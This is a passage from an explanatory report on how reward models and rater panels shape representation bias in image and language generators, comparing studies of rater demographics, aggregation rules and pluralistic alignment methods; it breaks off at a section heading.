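The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. Abdel Magid and colleagues deliberately started with many non-white people and reported how many changed. VCM-VC2 started with only 11% non-white people, so its white share could rise by at most 11 points. If 89% of those non-white people had become white, the white share would have reached about 99%. It reached 93% with HPSv2.1 and 87% with HPSv2.0, so the difference in counting doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

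The optimization method probably matters too. ReNO optimizes one picture for a high score over 100 rounds, and the generator never has to produce a varied set. Training on a reward changes the whole generator slightly at each step, while the video lessons limit how far it changes. ReNO might therefore reveal a preference in the reward that has little effect in ordinary training.

But the reward models ranked the groups differently even before any optimization, so the method can't fully explain the difference. Abdel Magid and colleagues do not state which version of HPS they used, and the two versions in the video study differed sharply on gender. One study also scored matched faces and people at work, while the other scored scenes that FLUX had generated from prompts naming an ethnic group. If FLUX made more attractive or more detailed pictures for some groups, those groups' scores would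 rise for reasons unrelated to race. The prompts also differed, covering jobs and personality traits in one study and everyday activities in the other.

Scoring both sets of pictures with the same version of HPS would settle much of this. For now, the noise experiment is good evidence that strongly optimizing for a preference score can remove non-white people from pictures. The video study is better evidence of what ordinary training does, and in that study training on the score mostly left a large white majority in place.

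### Choosing the winners by rule

If a reward model's bias carries over to the generator, a developer could give the reward model a bias that opposes the existing skew. Cai and colleagues tried this for gender. They paired generated pictures of men with generated pictures of women from the same ethnic group doing the same thing. With 100 pictures of each gender for every combination of ethnic group and activity, this gave 2.94 million pairs.

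They then made two datasets by labelling all the pairs so that the man always won in one and the woman always won in the other. They added about 538,000 pairs without faces from HPD v2 and trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from CLIP. The lean was +1.53 standard deviations in the model trained to favor men and −0.74 in the one trained to favor women.

Training VCM-VC2 towards the reward that favored men raised its gender score from 0.80 to 0.96, meaning 98% of the people were men. The reward that favored women lowered it to 0.31, or about 65% men. Even a dataset in which women won every pair did not lead to videos with equal numbers of men and women. HPSv2.1, which was not designed for this purpose, brought them slightly closer to equal.

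After training on the score that favored women, men made up about 55% of the East Asian people depicted but 70% of the Black people. The results also varied between activities, although the labelling rule was the same for all. Baking, sleeping and sweeping were among the activities where the share of women rose most. The overall gender ratio can therefore approach balance while most of the added women appear in domestic scenes, which would reduce one part of representation bias and worsen another.

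Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model, arguing that it would have reinforced the existing male majority. The odds formula implies that it would have left that majority unchanged, but in either case it would not have corrected the imbalance. They suggest mixing the two kinds of pairs until the videos are balanced.

The right mixture would suit only one generator. With a β of 0.1, a generator that draws 90% men would need a score in which women win about 55.5% of comparisons to draw equal numbers of men and women. The same score would make a generator that already draws equal numbers draw about 90% women. It would also worsen the skew in FLUX.1-dev, which already drew mostly female surgeons and hospital directors in the audit by Vandewiele and colleagues. A developer would have to measure each generator's skew before training and check it again afterwards.

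The experiment shows that a consistent preference in the data can change who appears, which is a necessary condition for diverse feedback to work. Its main limitation is that it doesn't show whether real people, even a more diverse group of raters, would supply such a preference. The researchers assigned the winners of the 2.94 million pairs by rule, so nobody looked at the pairs and decided that the woman's picture was better.

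A varied panel might well not. If its members' preferences cancelled out, a generator that started with 90% men would still draw 90% men.

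## Whether raters from different groups judge differently

Adding raters from more groups changes a reward score only if the new raters vote differently from the existing ones. To correct representation bias, they must also differ on something that affects who appears in the pictures. If women and men both pick the sharper of two pictures of doctors, adding women to the panel won't change the score.

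The preference data behind HPS v2 can't show whether groups vote differently, but several other datasets link each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

### Harm, quality and portrayal

A rater can judge whether an output is harmful, how good it is, or whether it portrays the rater's own group well, and these judgments can differ. For example, a Black woman might find a picture of a Black nurse harmless and well made, but still object that the generator shows Black women only as nurses.

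*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) built DIVE, a similar dataset for generated images. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) built D3 by asking people around the world how offensive they found social media comments. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) had people talk to chatbots and rate the replies.

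| Dataset | What people judged | Question | Raters | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | Is it unsafe on any of 16 criteria? | 104, all in the US | 104 |
| DIVE | 1,000 prompts with their generated images | How harmful is it to you, and to others? | 637, in the UK and US | About 32 |
| D3 | 4,554 social media comments | How offensive is it? | 4,309, in 21 countries | At least 24 |
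| PRISM | 8,011 chatbot conversations | How good is each reply? | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 1 |

DICES, DIVE and D3 cover harm, and PRISM covers quality. None of the four includes raters' judgments of whether an output portrays their own group well.

PRISM's design also makes it hard to compare how different groups rate responses. Each participant wrote an opening message, received replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Since everyone rated a different conversation, a group might give higher ratings because its members asked easier questions. The dataset has better evidence on what people choose to discuss. Kirk and colleagues found some links between identity and topic, but people from many backgrounds contributed to every topic.

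### Who the raters are

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that record both raters' demographics and where they come from. Only eight of more than a thousand candidates qualified. The table describes the raters whose data they analysed from four of these datasets. DICES-990, a larger companion to DICES-350, has raters in India and the United States.

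| | PRISM | DIVE | DICES-990 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters analysed | 1,303 | 636 | 119 | 4,309 |
| White | 68.5% | 20.1% | 22.7% | Not recorded |
| Asian | 7.0% | 39.9% | 44.5% | Not recorded |
| Black | 9.0% | 19.3% | 12.6% | Not recorded |
| Latino | 9.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% | Not recorded |
| Countries of residence | 34 | 2 | 2 | 21 |

PRISM draws raters from far more countries than DIVE, yet more than two thirds of its raters are White, partly because it includes samples designed to match the British and American censuses. Rastogi and colleagues set DIVE's mix by recruiting equal numbers from 30 groups, formed by crossing two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Two of those ethnicities, South Asian and East Asian, make up the 39.9%.

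Choosing a panel of raters therefore raises the same problem as choosing a reference distribution for pictures. A panel that matches a national census gives a small minority few votes, while a panel with equal groups gives each member of that minority more weight than members of larger groups. Equal groups are better for research, because the size of the smallest group limits how reliable a comparison between groups can be.

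None of the eight datasets balances its raters by both demographics and culture. DIVE's raters were born in 50 countries, but all lived in Britain or the United States, so the dataset contains little evidence of how people living in Lagos or Jakarta would judge the same images.

### Separating a group's view from individual taste

Raters disagree a great deal even within one group. To find a group effect, researchers must show that members agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measure this with a ratio:

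group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A value of 1 means that membership makes no difference. Suppose two groups of three people judge four pictures:

| Picture | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | Unsafe, unsafe, unsafe |
| 2 | Safe, safe, safe | Safe, safe, safe |
| 3 | Unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | Safe, safe, unsafe |
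| 4 | Unsafe, unsafe, safe | Safe, safe, safe |

The calculation for group A runs as follows:

1. Group A has three pairs of people, so there are 12 comparisons over the four pictures. The two people agree in 10 of them, or 83%.
2. There are nine ways to pair someone from A with someone from B, which gives 36 comparisons. They agree in 24, or 67%.
3. Half of all the answers are "unsafe", so two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Corrected agreement is the part above chance divided by the most it could be. Within the group it is (0.83 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.67, and between the groups it is 0.33.
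4. The index is 0.67 / 0.33, or 2.

To check whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculate the index. In this case, there are 20 ways to pick three people out of six, and four of them produce an index of 2. Chance alone would give a value this high one time in five, and six people are too few to show a group effect.

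The index can also make a small gap look large when overall agreement is low. In DICES-350, white men had a corrected agreement of 0.218 with each other and 0.173 with everyone else, for an index of 1.26. If answers were evenly split between safe and unsafe, those figures would mean that white men agreed with each other on about 61% of conversations and with everyone else on about 59%.

White men's result was unlikely to be chance, even after a correction for the number of groups tested. They chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", while the whole panel chose it slightly under twice as often. Asian women had an index of 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. But each of those groups had only nine members, so one unusual person could have changed the result noticeably.

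Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect in DICES-350. Which racial group agreed most internally depends on the measure. Latino raters agreed most on the chance-corrected measure, but white raters did when Aroyo and colleagues counted how many raters in each group gave the group's most common answer. A group that nearly always answers "safe" will have high raw agreement, and correcting for chance removes much of that agreement.

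### How far apart the groups are on harm

DIVE has the most relevant evidence, because its raters judged generated images. Rastogi and colleagues took the images from a public competition in which people tried to make generators produce something unsafe. They chose 450 images that involved bias, 300 that were sexually explicit and 250 that were violent, prioritizing images that earlier raters had disagreed about. Each person scored about 50 images on a five-point scale.

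The team expressed group differences as the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher harm score than a rater from another. A value of 0.50 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black above white raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z above Gen X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but with about 32,000 ratings, even the tiny difference between the generations was significant, so significance is little evidence that a difference matters. The gap between Black and white raters was the largest between any two ethnic groups, and it shrank by more than half when raters were asked about harm to others. People from different groups apparently have similar ideas of what others will find harmful, even when they react differently themselves.

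Raters in intersecting groups had more in common than raters in broad ones. The association index was 1.04 for Gen Z raters as a whole and about 1.4 for Black Gen Z raters. A developer who balanced a panel by age alone could therefore miss a view shared among younger Black raters.

Real safety checks use a handful of raters per image. To simulate this, the team repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then looked for images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. For South Asian, Latino and Black raters, the bias category had 24 to 28 such images out of 450, or 5% to 6%. Women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed in each category of harm. Because the team had favored divisive images, the share would probably be lower in an ordinary sample.

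Existing checks were also most likely to pass the bias images. Three checks, the majority vote of raters trained in safety policy and two automatic filters, all marked 307 of the 450 bias images as safe (68%), compared with 38% of the explicit images and 35% of the violent ones. When the team used DIVE's varied raters as the standard, all three checks often missed harm in the bias images. The policy raters and one filter missed less harm in the explicit and violent images, while the other filter did better only on the explicit ones. The team didn't know the policy raters' demographics, so those raters may have missed harm because of their training rather than their backgrounds.

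A more varied panel can be more lenient than the experts. In DICES-350, safety experts and the majority of the panel disagreed on 34% of the conversations: 30% were unsafe according to the experts but safe according to the panel, and 4% were the reverse. Majority voting may explain part of this, since a conversation that a third of the panel called unsafe can still count as safe.

Material about social groups seems to divide raters most. In D3, comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation produced more disagreement between regions than other comments did, including those the team had picked because earlier raters disagreed about them. The regions don't divide simply into the West and everywhere else. For example, one comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Most raters in North America, Oceania, Latin America and the Arab countries found it offensive,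 while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, India and East Asia did not.

### How much demographics, region and values explain

Average differences don't show how well a person's group predicts that person's ratings. For that, Saakyan and colleagues used multilevel models, which split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + chance

They then added the rater's age, gender and ethnicity, and measured how much of the variation in strictness these explained. They did the same with cultural zones, which group countries by their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. The table shows the percentage by which each addition reduced the variation between raters.

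| Dataset | Demographics | Cultural zone | Zone added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% | None |
| DICES-990 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| D3 (no ethnicity recorded) | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

Across all eight datasets, demographics and culture each accounted for about 5% of the variation in strictness on average, so about 95% was among people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, or of the same cultural zone. Adding culture to demographics improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. DIVE was one of the exceptions, perhaps because all its raters lived in one of two English-speaking countries.

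An earlier analysis of D3, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), came to a similar conclusion. It attributed 39.5% of the variance in ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region. Country and region thus account for about 8% of the variance that comes from raters, and differences between individuals within a country account for the rest. Average ratings still differed reliably in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, they ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and East Asia to 1.19 in the Arab countries.

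Moral values are one possible source of the individual differences. Everyone in D3 also completed a questionnaire about six moral concerns, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation). Differences in care and purity partly accounted for the gaps between regions. A person who scored one point above the national average on the five-point care scale rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, about a third of the gap between the most and least offended regions.

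The researchers conclude that individual values have more influence than national ones. However, the estimated effect of a country's average care score was 0.27, which is larger than the individual effect. With only 21 countries, that estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant, but the lack of significance doesn't show that national values matter less.

Sorting raters by values also didn't work consistently better than sorting them by region. When the D3 team sorted raters into six groups by moral profile, one group had an association index of 1.46 and another had only 0.75, which means its members agreed more with outsiders than with each other. The indexes for the eight regions ranged from 1.00 to 1.36. Recruiting raters by region is also much easier than recruiting them by a 36-question moral profile.

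Groups can disagree strongly about particular items even when average effects are small. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they stress survival or self-expression. They looked for items that only one quadrant would probably call unsafe. About 10% of items met this test in most datasets, and 13.9% did in DIVE. For example, all five raters from more traditional countries found a D3 comment attacking the Catholic Church offensive, but none of the eight raters from secular countries that value self-expression did.

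The 10% figure is probably too high. The researchers counted any rating above the lowest as "unsafe", and a quadrant needed only three raters. If a population is evenly split, three people drawn from it will all say "unsafe" one time in eight. With a stricter probability threshold, the share of such items fell to about 3%.

In two studies, language models were poor substitutes for raters a developer can't recruit. Rastogi and colleagues told a small model to answer as a member of each group, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with that group's ratings. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models on text, and on D3 none reliably did better than labelling everything unsafe. The models tested were small or fast, so stronger ones may do better.

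### Which groups differ on quality

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared how people of different ages, ethnicities and political views ranked the same chatbots, and found that rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among older users. People over 55 also declared ties more often than those under 35, in 12.5% of comparisons compared with 9.7%.

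In DIVE, by contrast, harm scores overall hardly differed by raters' age and differed most by their ethnicity. A panel balanced for one kind of judgement may therefore be badly balanced for another. Rank shifts can also exaggerate differences in taste, because a few votes can reorder models with nearly equal scores.

Neither result concerns who appears in an output. Someone can prefer a chatbot's tone or accuracy without expressing a view on whether the doctors it describes should be women.

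### When disagreement is not what it seems

Raters who choose different answers may disagree only slightly. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that making people choose one answer hides how often they accept several. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may choose 1957, when Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia, though both might accept either date.

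The researchers gave 20 Malaysians 107 questions on local issues, each with three answers written by language models. Three people judged each set and marked every answer as acceptable or not. In 85 of the 107 cases (79%), at least two answers won majority approval, so a system that keeps only the top answer would have discarded an answer that most of its raters accepted.

The experiment doesn't show that the disagreement came from culture, though the paper suggests it did. Participants accepted 65% of the answers. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have won a majority in about 80% of cases, almost exactly the observed figure. The researchers also assigned questions at random, without balancing Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous participants, so the data can't show whether those groups differ.

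The paper's basic point still applies to pictures. If raters split 55 to 45 between a picture of a male doctor and one of a female doctor, they could be two opposed groups, or nearly all of them could find either picture acceptable. A reward model can't distinguish these two cases.

A split vote also does not imply a split between groups. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked ten people to choose between two courses of action in each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas. Even where the ten were evenly divided, repeated answers from a single language model agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on average. The researchers could detect this loss of variety without knowing anyone's age or ethnicity. Developers who only want to preserve the range of opinion could do the same, but they would need demographic records to find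 out whether a particular group was being outvoted.

### Judging how one's own group appears

DIVE is more relevant than the other three datasets to how people are portrayed, because nearly half its images involve bias. But its raters, like ImageRewardDB's, judged one image at a time, so they couldn't object to a skew across a set of images. Its prompts also came from people trying to get a model to produce harmful images. The main comparisons combine images of many kinds of people, so they don't show whether Black raters are stricter about images of Black people in particular.

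A group difference as small as those in DIVE could matter if it applied to the choice of who appears. Suppose half of a panel picks the female doctor in 50% of pairs and the other half picks her in 57%. The full panel then picks her 53.5% of the time. In the earlier example, that rate moved the generator from 80% male doctors to an even split. But DIVE's 57% is a difference in harm scores, so it can't be read as a preference for one doctor over another.

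CulturalFrames, another of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, is more directly relevant because its 379 raters, from ten countries, judged whether about 3,500 generated images were stereotypical. Cultural zone accounted for 18.4% of the variation between raters, the largest share in any of the datasets, while demographics had no significant effect.

That figure may overstate how differently the raters judge, because people from each culture rated their own set of images. If the generators drew cruder stereotypes of one country than another, the first country's raters would give worse scores even if everyone applied the same standard. Having people from several countries rate the same images would show whether they judge differently. Researchers can use focus groups to ask people directly how they want to be shown, but not to measure how common a view is.

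## What raters are shown and how their disagreements are combined

Even if people from different groups judge pictures differently, recruiting more raters doesn't solve two problems. Raters who see one picture at a time can't object that nine in ten of the doctors generated are men, because no single picture shows the imbalance. Raters also choose only among the outputs a developer shows them, so if every picture is of a man, they can't choose one of a woman. When raters have a real choice and disagree, the developer needs an aggregation rule to combine their answers into one training signal.

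### Rating sets instead of single pictures

Suppose all hundred members of a panel want a set of pictures of doctors to show half men and half women. If they compare a picture of a man with an equally well-drawn picture of a woman, they have no reason to prefer either. Their votes split evenly, and the resulting neutral score leaves the generator's existing mix unchanged. If they instead compare a set of seven men and one woman with a set of four men and four women, all hundred pick the second set.

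Even a small set can reveal a strong skew. A generator that draws 90% men will put at least seven men in a set of eight about 81% of the time, while one with an even split will do so about 4% of the time. A milder skew is easy to miss, because a generator that draws 60% men will do so only about 11% of the time.

People find it hard to judge which of two sets of images is more diverse unless they know what to look for. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of this task on pairs of sets with predetermined right answers. When the question asked only which set was more diverse, people were right 30.0% of the time for sets of four and 26.7% for sets of eight, about as often as by guessing. Naming the attribute, such as the colour of apples, raised this to 82.5% and 53.3%. For sets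 of eight, accuracy rose to 77.9% when people first counted the different colours (or materials, or species) they could see.

The Google DeepMind team then collected 24,591 judgements from 20 people to compare five image generators. The raters agreed closely, with a score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the prompts covered food, nature and objects, and the team used the judgements to rank the generators, not to train them.

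For pictures of people, raters would have to count how many people belong to each group rather than just the number of groups, because a set of seven men and one woman contains two genders, as does a set of four men and four women. Naming the attribute probably matters even more for people than for apples. *Generalized People Diversity* (2024) found that raters give some personal attributes more weight than others when judging how varied a set of people is. A panel asked about diversity in general might reward varied skin tones and overlook that everyone in the set is young.

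Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, went further and trained a system on scores for whole sets. It works as follows:

1. A user types a prompt and sees the generator's usual pictures.
2. The user writes what should vary. One person, looking at pictures of people around a table with laptops, asked for variety in "people's ethnicity".
3. A language model writes a separate prompt for each picture in a new set.
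4. The image generator, which the team leaves unchanged, draws the set.
5. During training, a program scores how much the pictures differ in the respect the user named, and the language model learns to write prompts that raise the score.

The program in step 5 learned from people's judgements of how similar pictures look in a named respect. The score starts from the "effective number" of different pictures in the set, subtracts one and divides by the set size minus one. In a simplified case where the program treats all men as identical and men and women as completely different, a set of four would score like this:

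| Set | Effective number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four men | 1 | 0 |
| Three men and one woman | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Two men and two women | 2 | 0.33 |

Any score for single pictures that rates men and women equally cannot distinguish between these sets. A score for the whole set can therefore correct a skew that neutral votes on single pictures would leave unchanged.

Across four downloadable generators, T-DIG made sets of pictures 2.3 times as varied in the requested respect as the generators' usual output, while the match to the original prompt fell by less than 2%. Raters judged its sets more varied in 64% to 96% of comparisons with other methods. T-DIG takes a lot of computing because each training step generates and scores 256 pictures.

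T-DIG helps only users who ask for variety, so someone who types only "a photo of a doctor" gets the generator's default. The score also rewards variety in general, not any particular mix. To protect quality, the team penalized pictures that fell below the generator's usual score on HPSv3, a reward model that gives attractive faces higher scores. That penalty could make the language model less likely to prompt for people whose faces HPSv3 scores lower.

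### Raters can't choose what they aren't offered

In most preference datasets, raters compare outputs that one or more models generated independently. If an image generator draws 90% of doctors as men, then on average 81 of every 100 pairs show two men, 18 show a man and a woman, and one shows two women. Only the 18 mixed pairs can record a preference about gender. If a group appears in 1% of images, only about two pairs in 100 would let raters compare it with another group.

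In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta studied this limit in text. They first compared variation among people with variation among models. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers to cover a range of values, with two at opposite ends and one balanced. The fourth was the usual answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

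Most of the prompts contrasted either traditional and religious values with secular ones, or economic and physical security ("survival") with individual autonomy ("self-expression"). Scores on the traditional-secular scale ran from 0 for someone who always chose traditional answers to 1 for someone who always chose secular ones. Twenty-one language models then wrote their own answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o placed these answers on the same scales.

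People in every country were spread widely around the middle of both scales, while nearly all the models' English answers were both secular and focused on self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest score on both scales. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

The study probably overstates how much people differ. If the prompts were split evenly between the two scales, each person's score on a scale is based on about seven choices, so even people choosing at random would get a range of scores. But that noise can't explain why the models all lean to one side while people's scores centre on the middle.

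The models' lean toward certain values limits what raters can express. For example, someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a secular answer or one that draws on their faith. Sets of four answers from the same model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

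The researchers' remedy is "negatively correlated sampling", in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. To do this, they asked one model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value.

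To test whether this matters for training, the team took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and a varied set of answers that one model generated together. GPT-4o then played a rater who always favored one kind of value, such as traditional values, and the team trained two Llama models on its choices.

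Models fine-tuned on either kind of independent answers learned almost nothing, even from a rater with perfectly consistent preferences, because the candidates were too alike. They beat their untrained versions about as often as chance would predict, while models fine-tuned on the varied candidates won about 70% to 90% of the time. Asking one model for varied answers was therefore more useful than sampling 21 models separately. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the win rates may not match human judgments, but it scored all three versions.

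The team then used this sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset in which people make the choices.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical number of comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The raters come from the same five countries as the survey, and 2,215 of them form samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. In the first turn of each conversation, they chose among three varied answers and one ordinary Llama answer. They also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Many prompts were each judged by ten or more people, so researchers can separate differences between people from differences between conversations, which isn't possible with PRISM.

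The candidate responses in Community Alignment are text, and they vary in the values they express rather than in the people they depict. A developer could apply the same idea to images by showing raters a picture of a male doctor beside one of a female doctor. An image generator that draws one picture at a time can't coordinate such a pair by itself, so a language model would have to write both prompts together, as the one in T-DIG does. The developer would also have to choose which differences to offer, and raters couldn't vote on any others.

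### One disagreement, three answers

Now suppose that raters have a fair choice between output X and output Y. Of a hundred raters, 80 want X and 20 want Y. Count a rater's satisfaction as the share of outputs that are the kind they want. If p is the share of outputs that are X, the average satisfaction is:

0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6 × p

This keeps rising until p reaches 1, so the highest average comes from producing X every time. Other rules give other answers.

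| Rule | Outputs | Satisfaction of the 80 | Satisfaction of the 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the average | X every time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Match the raters' shares | 80% X, 20% Y | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Maximize the satisfaction of the worse-off group | 50% X, 50% Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training on a reward model gives nearly the same result as the first rule when the penalty for drifting from the original generator is weak. If the generator starts with an even split and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, an 80:20 vote against Y would reduce Y to about one in a million outputs.

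The rule determines whether recruiting more of the minority changes the output. If the number of panelists who want Y rises from 20 to 40, the first rule still produces X every time. The second rule raises the share of Y from 20% to 40%. The third changes nothing, because the two groups already had equal shares of the output. A developer who diversifies a panel and then maximizes the average may therefore spend money without changing the output, unless the new raters become the majority or have stronger preferences.

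A choice between two outputs doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one over the other. Suppose 80 raters prefer output X and 20 prefer output Y, but each of the 20 cares five times as much as each of the 80. Weighted by strength, the preferences would total 100 for Y and 80 for X, so producing Y every time would give the highest average satisfaction.

Choosing a rule also implicitly sets a reference distribution. If X and Y are pictures of two groups and each rater wants to see their own group, matching the raters' shares makes the panel the reference, while the third rule aims for equal shares. Differences between groups in DIVE's harm ratings are small, which suggests that real raters don't divide this neatly.

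Either rule can also go badly wrong, for example if Y is an insulting caricature that 20 people enjoy. Matching shares would put it in a fifth of the outputs, and helping the worse-off group would put it in half of them. Developers who use either rule therefore need someone to set limits on what raters can vote for.

### What the alternatives cost

Pluralistic alignment means training or steering models to reflect the differing values of many people rather than a single average. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims that researchers often confuse: covering the range of views people hold, following a particular view on request, and matching how common each view is. They add that a developer must say whose views count.

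In their hypothetical example, 80% of people in one group prefer option A, and 20% do in another group of the same size. A model predicts the reverse, 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The overall figure is 50% for both the people and the model, so the model appears perfect even though it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

*Max-min training* puts the third rule into practice. In outline, a developer trains a reward model on each group's votes, then repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the generator the lowest average score and adjusts the generator to raise that score. If the generator starts by producing only X, training adds Y until the two groups are equally satisfied.

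Optimizing for the worst-served group lowers the average score and requires more data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demographic Pluralism* that MaxMin-RLHF, a well-known version from 2024, needs training data prepared for each community. The groups' scores must also be comparable. Votes determine only the differences between scores, so one group could look better served than another just because all its scores are higher. The developer therefore has to choose a common baseline, such as each group's score for the original generator.

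*Separate reward models* can also steer a generator towards one group's preferences on request, without any compromise between groups. But dividing the votes by group leaves fewer raters for each model. The image dataset HPD v2 had 57 contractors, which would be fewer than two for each of the 30 groups in DIVE. The developer also has to decide which reward model to use for a user whose group is unknown, and which of a person's several groups should count. Most of the variation in how strictly people rate is within groups, so a group's model may fit many of its members poorly.

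*Modelling the full range of ratings* avoids deciding on groups in advance. Such a reward model might predict that 80% of people will like a picture and 20% will hate it, whereas an ordinary one would give it a single middling score. Training it requires each rater's answers, which public datasets often omit. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, urge developers to publish every rater's answers. They cite a finding that more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. They acknowledge that keeping every answer takes more money and computing. Developers must still choose a rule for acting on the full range of opinion.

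Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model one part of that range, the strength of preferences. Their method replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with an average over many possible strengths:

P(A beats B) = average over k of 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (s_A − s_B)))

The scores s_A and s_B are as before, and k is how sharply a rater distinguishes the two outputs. The team found that an ordinary training method fitted the choices of less common education groups worse than average, and that the overall score did not show this. On PRISM, their method fitted the choices of different groups better on average without reducing overall performance. The method requires extra computation, either 16 random draws per update or a sum of 1,000 terms.

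But k is always positive, so the formula assumes that all raters prefer the same output and differ only in how strongly. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it can't distinguish raters split into two equal, opposed camps from raters who have no preference.

*Demographic Pluralism* tries to match shares without collecting any votes. A language model generates several points of view for each demographic group in a country, predicts how each would answer a survey question, and combines the predictions. The researchers compared several ways to weight the groups, and overall, equal weights came slightly closer to real survey results than weights based on population. This is weak evidence for equal weighting as a principle, because the predictions were less accurate for groups with larger population weights, and equal weighting reduced the influence of those errors. The difference was also at most 0.008,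 while even the best results were about 0.24 away from a perfect match on the same measure.

*Personalization* seems to remove the conflict. If the 80 people who prefer X get X and the 20 who prefer Y get Y, everyone's satisfaction is 1. But the developer needs data about every user and has none about new users. Wu and Bodhwani also treat personalization as a separate aim, because predicting what one person wants doesn't show that a model represents the disagreements of a population.

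Personalization could worsen representation bias. A user who always picks male doctors would see only male doctors, and in experiments, seeing uniform sets of faces made viewers' beliefs about occupations more biased. Pictures also reach people who didn't request them. If a hospital employee generates a picture for a leaflet, the employee's preferences determine what thousands of patients see.

### Training on different groups' ratings

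*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the choice of raters and the handling of their disagreements affect language models. Between September 2024 and January 2025, the researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the research platform Prolific. Half were women, 68% were white, 13% were Black and only 4% were over sixty. Fifty-four per cent described themselves as liberal or rather liberal, and 19% as conservative or rather conservative.

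The team used an old language model without safety training and gave it prompts about gender, many taken from tests designed to provoke bad answers. To vary the answers, they sometimes told it how to respond, such as with empathy or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. That produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. About three people rated each answer, and in 85% of cases they didn't all give the same rating.

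Men had 18% lower odds than women of calling an answer toxic, though the paper describes this as men rating answers 18% less toxic. If half of women called an answer toxic, about 45% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving answers a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

#### What the groups' models did

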